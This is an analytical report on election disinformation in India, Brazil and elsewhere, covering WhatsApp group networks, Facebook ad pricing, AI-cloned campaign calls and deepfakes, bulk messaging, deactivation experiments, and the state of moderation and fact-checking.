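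In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) estimated how far different messages travel. Nobody can see a message's full path, so they recorded when copies appeared in 5,953 groups whose data had been donated and estimated the rest. Their model treats the path as a tree with a breadth, the number of new groups each group passes the message to, and a depth, the number of steps. With a breadth of three, four steps reach 120 further groups and a fifth adds 243 more, so small differences in breadth or depth make a large difference to the size of the audience. Messages that a fact-checker had labelled as misinformation, hate speech or propaganda spread wider and deeper than other messages.

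That could mean that people prefer to forward inflammatory content, or that organised groups push it harder. The study can't separate the two explanations, but the second would support Singh's argument. *Political Manipulation of the Israel-Hamas Conflict on WhatsApp in India* (Garimella, 2026) gives him some support. It describes an orchestrated campaign that used the war in Gaza to spread anti-Muslim messages and praise the Indian government. The network could turn a foreign war into domestic campaign material within its existing groups, so it was not short of content.

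Singh went further and told Rest of World that "better narrative does not ensure a win, better distribution does". Election results contradict this. The BJP lost Himachal Pradesh to Congress in December 2022, five years after Bragta's team had finished setting up its groups there. It won Mandi and the state's other three parliamentary seats in 2024 but lost its national majority in the same election. The network may well have gained the party votes each time. In a 2026 interview, *Misinformation on WhatsApp*, Garimella questions whether false messages on the platform have the effects that most people, himself included, had assumed.

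### The price of a view on Facebook

Parties can also buy distribution. In March 2022 the investigative groups The Reporters' Collective and ad.watch published an analysis of what Facebook had charged Indian parties for advertising. According to The Wire, the BJP, its candidates and its affiliates paid an average of 41,844 rupees for a million views, while Congress and its affiliates paid 53,776, nearly 29 per cent more. NewsClick's *Algorithm of Ad Advantage* reports that the BJP got the lower price in nine of the ten elections studied. Quartz puts Congress's spending at 841,000 dollars, which would have bought about 1.2 billion views at Congress's price and 1.5 billion at the BJP's.

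The investigators also found surrogate advertisers, which promote a party without belonging to it. According to NewsClick's *BJP Gets Cheaper Ad Rates on Facebook Due to its Polarising Content*, a company called New Emerging World of Journalism, funded by the telecoms firm Reliance Jio, spent 5.2 million rupees on 718 advertisements that promoted the BJP and attacked its rivals. A voter who saw one would have thought it came from a news company.

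Meta did not address the specific findings on price. It replied, "We apply our policies uniformly without regard to anyone's political positions." Uniform policies can still produce a price gap, because the price in Facebook's auction depends on how much other advertisers want the same audience and how relevant its software predicts the advertisement will be to that audience.

Suppose a soap company will pay 60 rupees to show its advertisement a thousand times, and two parties want the same slots. The platform gives each party's advertisement a credit for expected relevance, then charges the winner just enough that its payment and credit together beat the soap company's bid. A party with a credit of 18 rupees pays 42, and a party with a credit of 6 pays 54. The credits are invented, but they reproduce the reported gap almost exactly, so the gap could arise without anyone at the platform favouring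 either party. A party with more enthusiastic followers or angrier advertisements tends to earn a larger credit. The investigators thought the BJP's prices were low because its content was divisive.

The price gap may also reflect whom each party targeted. Well-off city dwellers cost more to reach than villagers because more companies compete to advertise to them, so a party that targets them pays more per view. The Wire noted that it was unclear how much the parties' target audiences differed. Ruling out this explanation would require running matched advertisements for both parties to the same people at the same time. A similar gap in the United States, where Donald Trump paid less than Joe Biden in 2020, has the same two possible explanations.

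Even an unintended gap in ad prices comes from the platform, and it can tilt an election. Laura Edelson, a researcher at New York University, said in NYU Tandon's *Facebook charged BJP less for India election ads than others* that such disparities seriously affect parties' ability to reach voters. The auction also blurs Singh's distinction between content and distribution, because provocative content costs less to distribute on Facebook. A campaign could pay less per view by having a language model draft a hundred versions of an ad and keeping the one people click on.

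### How much of it was made with AI

The best-known measurement of AI content on Indian WhatsApp found little of it. Garimella and Chauchard (2024), in *How prevalent is AI misinformation?*, examined 1,858 viral items from roughly two million messages donated by users. They found that fewer than two dozen, or little more than 1 per cent, were made with generative AI.

In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, an earlier draft of this work, Garimella describes such items. About 400 people in rural northern India had shared messages from over 1,000 groups, and he and his colleagues checked by hand more than 2,000 items that had gone viral between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen were AI-made. Some were deceptive, such as pictures of a gleaming railway station in Ayodhya that did not exist. Others showed muscular Hindu gods and monks, and in one video a monk gave a hateful speech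 about Muslims. One mocked Gandhi by showing him rushing to Gaza with spinning wheels.

The finding has limits that matter more now than they did in 2024. In the earlier draft, Garimella reported no detectable AI-written text but noted that such text is hard to recognise. The count could therefore have missed ChatGPT captions of the kind an Indian influencer described to Daepp and colleagues. People identified the AI items by eye, so they would have missed a good enough fake. The donors were not a representative sample, and they chose which groups to share. The study looked only at messages with the "forwarded many times" tag, which WhatsApp adds after five forwards, so it would have missed anything made for a single voter. It is strong evidence that AI pictures had not taken over rural WhatsApp by late 2023, but it provides little evidence about what campaigns were doing with text.

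Fact-checkers' figures suggest that AI content has since become much more common. The Indian fact-checkers Alt News and BOOM reported that synthetic media was not a significant share of the false claims they debunked during the 2024 general election. In 2025, however, 219 of BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks involved AI, according to Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality*. That is 20.5 per cent, more than double the share in 2024.

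Comparing BOOM's figure with Garimella and Chauchard's 1 per cent doesn't measure growth. BOOM counts falsehoods that its staff chose to investigate, and they may choose AI fakes because those are new and of interest to readers. Much of what goes viral on WhatsApp is old material that can keep spreading without a new video. Garimella told the news site Context in 2024 that fact-checkers had already dealt with 40 per cent of the viral content being forwarded, often many times over.

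### Cloned voices and dubbed speeches

Campaigns meanwhile used AI openly, in ways that a search for viral fakes would miss. In the two months before the 2024 general election, voters received more than 50 million calls in the cloned voices of political leaders, Outlook India reports. Software clones a voice from recordings and can then read any script in that voice, including the listener's name if the campaign has it. One estimate puts the cost of the calls at an eighth of a traditional call centre's.

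Fifty million calls would reach about one in 20 eligible voters, or fewer if some people got several. Nobody has published how many of those people stayed on the line or whether the calls changed their votes. A call centre's main expense is paying people to talk. A voice clone replaces those people and also delivers the message, whereas in the Philippines a language model replaced only the cheapest part of the job. A small party with a list of phone numbers and no volunteers could reach voters this way, which is the best argument against the view that AI helps only with content.

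The other large gain is translation, since India has so many languages. Campaign teams dubbed candidates' speeches into languages the candidates did not speak and sent festival greetings in their voices. Marketing firms used ChatGPT and Claude to write personal messages in local dialects. Some campaigns put chatbots on WhatsApp and Telegram to answer voters' questions, and kept them running during the legally required campaign silence before polling.

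Daepp and colleagues interviewed people in India just after the 2024 vote. They sort AI portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious and whether the portrayal is flattering. They use "deepfake" for only one of the four combinations, which is narrower than its usual meaning.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters the candidate | "Soft fake": Modi's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fake": a speech dubbed with the candidate's permission |
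| Attacks the candidate | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake": a speech altered to add something controversial |

Most of what their Indian interviewees made fell outside the last category. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an AI start-up, stopped making political videos for a time after a fake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal, and later visibly watermarked his work. Indian fact-checkers noticed fewer voice clones from one popular tool after it began charging a dollar a month. The fee itself seems to have mattered less than the fact that users could be traced through their payment accounts.

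Daepp and colleagues worry more about AI being used to produce large numbers of posts that go undetected. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to take a set of posts for genuine public agreement when AI had varied the wording than when the posts were copies. Their own evidence is weaker on how common these uses of AI are. The Indian creators agreed to talk, some under their own names, and had good reason to present their work as harmless. In Taiwan the team interviewed only fact-checkers, officials and others who fight propaganda. This difference in interviewees may explain some of the contrast they draw between playful uses of AI in India and hostile ones in Taiwan.

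### State elections and the rules since 2024

Prateek Waghre (2026), a technology policy researcher, offers a different explanation for the limited use of deceptive synthetic media in India's 2024 election. *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* argues that parties were willing to use it but lacked the tools and capacity. In February 2024, 15 organisations asked India's parties to promise not to make deceptive synthetic media, and none made that promise.

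Later events support him, at least about parties. On the eve of polling in Maharashtra in November 2024, the BJP's official account posted audio clips that it said were leaked and that implicated a rival politician in a scam. Fact-checkers' analyses suggest that at least three of the clips were AI-generated. During 2025 the party's official accounts, especially in Assam and Delhi, repeatedly posted AI material demonising Muslims and Congress leaders. The opposition also used AI, in one case to show Modi's late mother scolding him. Daepp and colleagues found that freelancers like Jadoun fear arrest and losing clients, but a ruling party evidently does not.

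Anonymous fakes also became routine in state elections. In Bihar in 2025, BOOM published 77 fact-checks of deepfakes and other AI-made political content, including a video in which the actor Manoj Bajpayee appeared to endorse a party he had never supported. Before the 2026 election in Assam, a fake bulletin attributed to the television channel Aaj Tak showed an anchor warning that a leaked intelligence report predicted a setback for the BJP. Some synthetic videos were not attacks, such as a fake video of V. D. Satheesan, the chief minister of Kerala, dancing, which millions watched in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026).

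India now has detailed rules on synthetic content. In May 2024 the Election Commission told parties to remove unlawful synthetic content within three hours of learning of it, and in January 2025 it told them to label the synthetic content they make. In October 2025 it required labels to cover at least 10 per cent of the visible area, and required parties to name whoever made the content, keep records of it and get consent from anyone whose face or voice appears. Rules for platforms followed on 10 February 2026. They require labels and information about a file's origin, and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content once it is flagged, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The legal publisher Chambers reports that large platforms must also ask users whether a post is synthetic and check the answer. Open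 Magazine notes that India still has no single law against copying a person's face or voice.

Enforcement has been weak against powerful offenders. Waghre found no public sign that the commission acted on the Maharashtra audio, which was still online in January 2026, and few of the BJP's AI posts carried the required label. Opposition parties already accuse the commission of favouring the BJP, so its silence further damages its credibility. In May 2024, Modi called an AI video of himself dancing a "delight", after police in Kolkata had threatened people who shared a similar video of West Bengal's chief minister.

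The rules also fit public platforms far better than the network in Mandi. WhatsApp can't check a video in an encrypted group for a missing label, and a false caption can spread through a town in minutes, well within the three-hour limit. Seven states vote in 2027, including Himachal Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies expect "anti-national elements" to spread AI videos of top politicians, but many of the unlabelled posts on Waghre's list came from the official accounts of India's governing party.

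## Did mass messaging change votes? Brazil in 2018 and 2022

Indian parties spend years building WhatsApp groups with volunteers. During Brazil's 2018 presidential campaign, marketing agencies sold software that reached voters faster by sending the same message to long lists of phone numbers. Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right congressman, beat Fernando Haddad of the Workers' Party by 55 per cent to 45 in the runoff on 28 October. Brazil has since been a standard example of electoral manipulation on private apps. Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) still lists it among the countries where coordinated campaigns imitate grassroots messages in encrypted groups.

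### How agencies reached strangers' phones

A BBC investigation found that campaigners for various parties used software to copy people's contact details, including phone numbers, from Facebook and then messaged them in bulk, according to IAPP's *WhatsApp utilized in mass messaging for political advertising in Brazil*.

Accounts are harder to get, because each one needs its own phone number and Brazilians must give a tax number to register a SIM card. According to The Rio Times (2019), the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that marketing companies had fraudulently used other people's tax numbers and that some messages were sent through foreign agencies.

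WhatsApp cannot read encrypted messages, so it looks for accounts that appear automated. It told a congressional inquiry that it had banned more than 400,000 Brazilian accounts between 15 August and 28 October 2018 (Engadget, *WhatsApp banned over 400,000 accounts during Brazil's election*, 2019). The figure covers all automated and bulk messaging, so it may include accounts run by shops and fraudsters, and it doesn't show how many messages reached people before the bans.

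The scandal broke on 18 October, ten days before the runoff. *Folha* reported that companies had bought bulk messages attacking the Workers' Party, in contracts worth up to 12 million reais, according to O Popular's *Cassação de Bolsonaro e Mourão é rejeitada sob recados do TSE*. The companies planned to send hundreds of millions of messages in the final week, according to a *New York Times* summary quoted by Nieman Lab. Such payments would have been undeclared campaign money, and Brazil has barred companies from donating to campaigns since 2015.

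The next day WhatsApp banned the accounts of four agencies, Quickmobile, Yacows, Croc Services and SMS Market, and told them to stop messaging numbers they had acquired irregularly. Quartz's *A bombshell report links WhatsApp fake news to Brazil’s presidential frontrunner* adds that Bolsonaro's son Flávio complained that WhatsApp had banned his account too. Some of the planned messages may therefore never have been sent. In any case, they would have come after the first round, which Bolsonaro had won by 46 per cent to 29.

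WhatsApp first publicly admitted in 2019 that companies had sent bulk election messages. Ben Supple, who managed its election policy, said they had done so "to reach a large number of people", in breach of its terms. The company had been more reassuring during the 2018 campaign, when Daniels wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that over 90 per cent of messages in the country were one-to-one and that most groups had about six members. But an agency's message to a stranger's number is also one-to-one, so the first figure is weak evidence about the extent of bulk sending.

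A *Guardian* analysis, which Engadget cites, found false claims in 42 per cent of the right-wing messages it sampled and 3 per cent of the left-wing ones. This difference doesn't show who paid for the messages. Right-wing WhatsApp groups were also more active than left-wing ones in 2018, and enthusiastic supporters can spread falsehoods without an agency's help.

### What the electoral court found

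The Workers' Party brought two cases asking the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) to remove Bolsonaro and his vice-president, Hamilton Mourão, from office. The court can do this if a campaign commits a serious abuse of economic power or of the media. Salomão (2021), the lead judge's opinion, accepted that bulk messaging had taken place but found no proof that it was serious enough to justify removal.

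Salomão proposed five tests for seriousness, which Fachin, another judge, listed: whether the messages were negative or false, how voters responded, how many messages were sent, how far the candidates took part and whether companies paid. Salomão saw signs that Bolsonaro knew false news was being produced. But nobody had proved what the messages said or how they affected voters, and O Popular's *TSE tem 3 votos contra cassação de Bolsonaro* quotes Salomão as saying that proof of bulk sending did not automatically show that companies had financed it.

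All seven judges voted to dismiss the cases on 28 October 2021, three years after the runoff. Congresso em Foco's *Por unanimidade, TSE arquiva pedido de cassação de chapa Bolsonaro-Mourão* reports that Salomão objected to the plaintiffs' use of news articles as evidence.

| Question | *Folha*'s reporting | WhatsApp's admission | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did agencies send messages in bulk? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
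| Did companies pay for it? | Yes, to help Bolsonaro | Named no clients | Not proven |
| What did the messages say? | They attacked the Workers' Party | Gave no details | Not proven |
| Did they affect voters? | Not measured | Not measured | Not proven |

The ruling leaves open whether the messages had an effect, because the plaintiffs had to prove the content and impact of encrypted messages years later, which may be impossible even when the impact was real. The judges also decided that bulk messaging with disinformation could count as an abuse in future elections. Two months later they wrote this into the rules for 2022 and warned that winning candidates could lose their office over it, according to O Popular's *TSE reforça que disparo em massa pode levar a cassação de mandato*.

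### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp also tightened its limits on forwarding. In 2018 it let most users forward a message to at most 20 chats at once, and in January 2019 it cut this to five. Since April 2020 it has let users forward a message already tagged "forwarded many times" to only one chat at a time. If everyone used the full allowance once, four rounds of forwarding would reach 160,000 chats with a limit of 20 and 625 with a limit of five. The real difference is much smaller, since most people forward a message to a few chats at most and a determined user can forward it repeatedly.

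WhatsApp said that forwarding of the most-forwarded messages fell by 70 per cent after the 2020 change. The company's figure excludes text that people copy and paste, and it doesn't measure how many fewer people saw a given rumour. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) simulated the earlier limits with data from public groups and found that the limits slowed the spread of messages considerably but did not stop highly viral ones. A delay of a few days could still matter just before a vote.

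None of these limits would have stopped the agencies of 2018, whose software could send a new message to each number without forwarding anything. Only detecting the sending accounts helps against such software. The TSE also took complaints from voters and received 1,037 in one month of an election campaign. These led to 720 valid accounts, and WhatsApp banned 256 of them. Its own systems had already caught more than 80 per cent of those 256, so voters' complaints added about 50 bans at most.

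### The 2022 election and the riot in Brasília

The court renewed its partnership with WhatsApp for 2022 and signed agreements with Twitter, the video app Kwai and other platforms, according to *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024). By then President Bolsonaro was a leading source of claims about fraud. In July 2021 he attacked the voting system in a live broadcast, which later came up in the case that barred him from office, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *TSE forma maioria para rejeitar recurso de Bolsonaro contra inelegibilidade* (2023). He lost the 2022 runoff to Lula by 49.1 per cent to 50.9. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

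Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to Brazil's 2022 General Elections* describes WhatsApp and Telegram as the permanent infrastructure of a disinformation campaign in which ordinary users took part. The evidence supports the claim that these apps carried false stories about voting machines and helped people organise. It doesn't show that the apps were necessary for the riot. The president was also making similar claims in public, and in 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup.

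The rumour was also older than the 2022 campaign. In 2018 the fact-checking project Comprova received 100,000 messages through its WhatsApp tipline. Burgos writes in *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* that the most typical rumour showed a real picture of voting machines out of context and alleged fraud against Bolsonaro, who went on to win. Four years of such messages may have reduced trust in the vote, but people who already distrusted the machines would also have been keener to share such rumours.

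### Three weeks without pictures or video

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports the best available test of what WhatsApp content does to Brazilian voters. In the weeks before the first round of the 2022 election, the researchers paid people to go without WhatsApp images, video and audio, which carry most viral rumours. Participants turned off automatic downloads and agreed not to open any media they received. The researchers did not ask anyone to quit the app, because Brazilians depend on it for work and family life.

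The team recruited participants through Facebook advertisements. They invited 1,135 people, enrolled 773 and got complete answers from 732, according to their 2023 talk, *The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes*. They randomly assigned participants to give up media either for three weeks, ending three days after the vote, or for only three days, as a comparison group. Participants sent screenshots of WhatsApp's storage page so that the team could check that they were complying.

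Afterwards, everyone saw eight headlines, four true and four false, and said whether they had come across each one and whether they believed it. One false rumour was that a vote for president would not count if the voter left the other contests blank.

People who gave up media for three weeks recalled fewer false rumours, by 0.38 SD. Their recall of true news also fell, but by much less. They did not differ detectably from the comparison group in how well they told true headlines from false ones, in political polarisation or in well-being. The polarisation questions covered feelings about the other candidate's voters, willingness to mix with them, and views on issues such as abortion and gun control.

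A rough calculation for 732 people in two equal groups gives a margin of error of about 0.14 SD either way, so the fall in recall was probably between 0.24 and 0.52 SD. But a study of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would make the estimates somewhat more precise. In the 2023 talk, Ventura and colleagues said they were "unable to detect small to moderate effects" on attitudes. Ventura and Tucker call the study "low-powered" in *Deactivation Experiments* (2025).

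The average also combined opposite results for two groups. People who had received political content on WhatsApp several times a day got better at spotting false rumours during the break, while those who had rarely received it got worse. The second group may have lost more useful news than propaganda. These subgroup results come from a small sample and are less certain than the overall result, but they suggest that the people who receive rumours most often may also be the most affected by them.

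None of the study's hypotheses concerned vote choice. The study also tested an unusually settled electorate, because voters in 2022 were choosing between a sitting president and a former one. In 2018, Haddad had replaced Lula as their party's candidate less than a month before the first round, and voters who knew little about him may have been easier to influence.

### Experiments in India, South Africa and elsewhere

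The researchers repeated the test in 2024 before general elections in India and South Africa and local elections in Brazil. They paid some participants to avoid multimedia for four weeks and others to limit WhatsApp to 10 minutes a day. The final sample was 2,220 people: 653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil (Ventura 2025, *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*).

According to the abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, participants saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil arguments but also kept up less with political news. Their political attitudes did not shift. They felt better, especially if they spent the time they freed up offline. If the three groups were equal in size, the pooled study could reliably detect differences of about 0.15 SD between a treatment group and the comparison group. This makes a large short-run effect on attitudes unlikely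 in all three countries, but the study could have missed smaller effects.

Results from Facebook vary more by country. Americans who left Facebook before the 2018 mid-term elections became less polarised, but people in Bosnia and Herzegovina who left it ended up with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups. A break from a platform also cuts off contact with people who disagree, which may matter more where ethnic groups live apart. *Deactivation Experiment*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes plans for a much larger study in 23 countries, after pilots with 894 people in three countries.

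Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, tested the effect of adding political messages instead of removing them. Before the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, he offered WhatsApp users a link to a group run by one of the two main parties. He randomly assigned the 1,491 who clicked to the real group, a copy that showed only party officials' posts, or no group. About four weeks later, 83 per cent of them answered a second survey.

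Members of the real groups moved 0.07 standard deviations (SD) towards the party that ran their group. Among people who started out indifferent between the parties, the shift was 0.20 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.16. The groups also made people slightly better at telling true news from false. Officials' posts on their own had no significant effect on preferences. In the real groups, only seven of the 113 posts a day came from officials, and Carney concludes that most of the persuasion came from exchanges between ordinary members.

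The average effect Carney found is about a third of the smallest that the 2022 Brazilian experiment could reliably detect, so the two results are compatible. His findings also count against the claim that the 2018 agencies had a powerful way to change votes, because a bulk message from a stranger is more like an official's post than a conversation. The comparison is imperfect because the officials in Tamil Nadu posted professional campaign material under the party's name, whereas some of the Brazilian messages were slanders, which relatives may have passed on. Carney's findings are also harder to generalise because only 7 per cent of his participants were women.

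Members of the real groups in Tamil Nadu were 2.4 percentage points more likely to say they had voted for the party. This result was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to measure votes well, but it gives a sense of scale. A direct switch of 2.4 per cent of all voters would not have changed the winner in 2018, when 5.1 per cent would have had to switch. For bulk messaging to have elected Bolsonaro, it would have had to be considerably more persuasive than the Tamil Nadu groups. In 2022 a switch of 0.9 per cent would have been enough, so messages with the Tamil Nadu effect could have decided the result by reaching about two-fifths of voters.

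### Why message counts cannot settle it

Party groups on WhatsApp attract existing supporters. In Carney's study, about 75 per cent of the people who most liked a party accepted the link to its group, compared with about 25 per cent of those who liked it least. Many accounts of 2018 point out that the candidate with the most WhatsApp activity won, but this selection makes his win weak evidence that the messages changed votes.

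The same problem arises in comparisons between towns or states. A popular candidate has more volunteers, who send more messages, so message volume and vote share rise together even if the messages persuade nobody. If a campaign instead sends more messages where it is losing, effective messages appear to lose votes. Statistical controls help only if researchers know why the campaign sent its messages where it did, and agencies paid in secret don't publish their plans. Message counts also come mostly from public groups, so they omit whatever an agency sent directly to individuals.

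More messages don't necessarily have more effect either. In Tamil Nadu, real groups with above-average traffic did not influence their members more than quieter groups did.

Surveys have similar limits. *Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation* (Kalogeropoulos and Rossini, 2025) found in two representative Brazilian samples that people in WhatsApp groups with strangers saw and believed more misinformation. Such groups may mislead their members, or they may attract people who already believe false stories. *Don't talk to strangers?* (Rossini and Kalogeropoulos, 2023) linked membership in these groups to becoming more misinformed about Covid-19 between two surveys. That is better evidence of a gradual effect, but people still chose which groups to join.

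### Effects beyond persuasion

The null results count against the strongest claims about mass messaging. If a month of WhatsApp content regularly changed what most voters believed, a month without much of it should have made a visible difference. But a short break can't undo years of earlier messages, and participants could still hear the rumours from friends and relatives who were seeing them. Ventura and colleagues warned in another 2023 talk, *WhatsApp increases users' exposure to false rumors*, that it "would be a mistake to conclude that WhatsApp plays no role in politics". They had not ruled out that malicious actors use the app to mobilise and organise people.

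Mobilisation is especially hard to detect in an experiment on ordinary users. Only a few thousand people took part in the riot, fewer than one in 10,000 of the 58 million who voted for Bolsonaro in 2022. An experiment with 732 people would probably include none of them. A message that leaves average opinion unchanged can still bring a crowd to the capital if it reaches the few people willing to come and gives them a time.

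Some effects depend on how a few powerful or prominent people behave. Patrícia Campos Mello, who wrote the *Folha* report, was the target of a sexual smear, and a court ordered Bolsonaro to pay her damages for repeating it. Abuse like this can discourage other journalists from investigating, which affects what all voters read, including those who never saw the abuse. A deactivation experiment would not reveal this harm, because it affects both of the groups being compared.

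Effects on trust in elections are hard to measure for the same reason. When a president repeats a rumour about voting machines, people hear it on television, in church and from their families, whether or not they download videos on WhatsApp. An experiment that blocks one of these channels for a few weeks can measure only what that channel adds during that time. It can't measure the effect of the fraud rumours Brazilians had already been sharing on WhatsApp for at least four years before the attack on Brasília.

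## How much moderation and fact-checking there is, and what it changes

Rumours about Brazil's voting machines persisted despite account bans, forwarding limits and a busy WhatsApp tipline. Sophie Zhang and Odanga Madung blame such failures on platforms making too little effort outside the West. But more effort would help only if moderation and fact-checking change what people see or believe, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

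### Who reviews which language

Platforms usually moderate in two stages. Software called a classifier, trained on examples in a particular language, looks for posts that probably break a rule. It removes the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to human reviewers. If a language has no good classifier, reviewers mostly see posts that users report.

The most quoted figures on moderation come from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. Facebook devoted 87 per cent of its budget for classifying misinformation to the United States and 13 per cent to the rest of the world. North Americans made up about a tenth of its daily users, so each of them got roughly 60 times as much of this work as a user elsewhere. Facebook replied that the figures left out its third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States.

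The same documents included a complaint that Facebook lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, which left much anti-Muslim material in India unflagged. The company said it had introduced hate-speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020, but that does not show how well they worked. Mixed speech such as Taglish or Nairobi's Sheng is harder for software to process than the languages it combines.

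European Union law makes large platforms publish the number of moderators and the error rates of their moderation software for each official EU language. These include Portuguese, but the figures describe moderation for Europeans. Platforms publish nothing comparable for Hindi, Bengali, Tagalog or Swahili, so nobody outside the companies can say which of the four countries gets the most moderation for its size.

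Kenya's case is better known because the moderators went to court. From 2019 the outsourcing company Sama employed people in Nairobi to review Facebook posts from much of sub-Saharan Africa. *Time* magazine reported in 2022 that some of them took home as little as $1.50 an hour for watching killings and abuse. Sama gave up the work in early 2023, a few months after Kenya's election, and laid off about 260 moderators who knew the region's languages and politics. More than 180 sued, and a Kenyan psychiatrist later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in over 140. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta in Kenya.

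Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to follow public posts, and replaced it with a library open mainly to approved academics and non-profit groups. *Transparency under threat*, an October 2025 report from the NetLab research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, covers the change.

### Fewer fact-checkers, with less money

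Fact-checkers in Meta's programme rate claims but do not remove anything. Meta labels posts that repeat a rated claim and shows them to fewer people. Meta has not disclosed exactly how a "false" rating limits a post's distribution, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception.

Meta ended the programme in the United States in 2025 but kept it elsewhere. Indicator confirmed that the company had renewed many foreign contracts to the end of 2026, often for much less money. Meta cut fees in India by between a third and a half for six months, The Wire reported, citing *The Hindu*. India once had 11 fact-checking partners covering 15 languages, more partners than any other country, according to Meta's *Expanding Our Third-Party Fact Checking Program in India* (2022).

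These cuts hurt because many organisations had few other customers. Ryan's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 fact-checking projects in Meta's programme, about a third of the world's total. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. On average, Meta's share of their revenue fell from 45.5 per cent in 2024 to 34.3 per cent in 2025, and TikTok's from 11.9 to 5.1 per cent. The closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, removed another source of money, especially in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe. By the end of 2025, 38.3 per cent of the organisations had cut staff, and 22.6 per cent of those that answered called themselves financially sustainable.

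Most fact-checking projects are still working, however. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) found 437 active projects in June, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten opened in 2025 and more than 30 closed. In the network's survey, 62 per cent said their audience had grown, though fewer covered elections and political claims than the year before.

The amount of fact-checking varies a lot between the four countries. Ryan counts about two dozen projects in India. Asia Sentinel's *Meta’s Breakup With US Fact-Checkers* lists four organisations in the Philippines, including VERA Files, which has about 15 journalists. Meta's directory of WhatsApp tiplines lists many numbers for India but only one for Kenya, which belongs to PesaCheck.

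| | Philippines | India | Brazil | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | Four organisations | About two dozen projects | Several established ones, including Lupa | Few, with one tipline in Meta's directory |
| Published moderator numbers | None for Tagalog | None for Hindi or Bengali | Only for Portuguese in the EU | None for Swahili |
| Official powers | Disinformation bills pending in June 2026 | Can make platforms remove unlawful content within three hours | Electoral court can order removals, and platforms are liable after notice | A commission threatened Facebook with suspension in 2022, and ministers overruled it |

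"Weak moderation" therefore means something different in each country. India has many fact-checkers and a strong state, but the state's own claims also need checking. Brazil has a court that can act within days. Kenya, which votes in August 2027, has the least fact-checking and enforcement, and its hate-speech commission found in 2022 that it could not carry out a threat it had made.

### What Community Notes would replace

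Meta intends to replace fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. Other users rate each proposed note, and Meta publishes it only if enough users whose past ratings usually disagree find it helpful. This requirement is meant to stop one side from using notes to attack the other.

Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries on 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). None of the four countries in this report is among them. Meta hopes the notes will make fact-checkers unnecessary in the test countries but gave no date. Many of the contracts that Indicator described expire at the end of this month. If Meta lets any lapse in Kenya, the fact-checkers affected would have about seven months to find other money before the vote.

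Meta says it puts volunteer-written notes on twice as many American posts a day as fact-checkers used to label. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3 per cent carried a note, compared with 20.5 per cent of debunked posts on X, which has run such a system for longer. Meta's claim and this count can both be right, since volunteers may be annotating different posts from the ones AFP debunked. Mantzarlis helped set up Meta's fact-checking programme in 2016 and is not a neutral judge of its replacement, but the count is simple enough for others to repeat. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviewed notes during the American mid-terms and concluded that volunteers behave differently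 from professional fact-checkers.

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, advised the company in March 2026 not to expand Community Notes, at least at first, to countries with a history of large disinformation networks (*Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*). It also recommended a delay where Meta can't handle the mix of languages, and extreme caution where divisions that drive violence run along several lines at once, such as religion, language and caste. The Philippines fits the first description and India the other two. In Kenya, where leaders change allies between elections, users' past ratings of notes may also be a poor guide to who disagrees with whom.

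Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* that it will consider these factors and may delay a launch around an election, but it made no commitment to any specific country. The September list includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, although the Board had advised against launching in repressive countries until Meta could show that it protects contributors' identities.

Notes also apply only to unpaid public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. They don't cover advertisements or WhatsApp, two of the channels that mattered most in the four countries.

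### Sending in false adverts

Advertisements are the easiest part of moderation to test, because platforms review them before publication. Investigators write an advertisement that plainly breaks the rules and submit it with a future start date. They see whether the platform approves it, then cancel it before any voter sees it.

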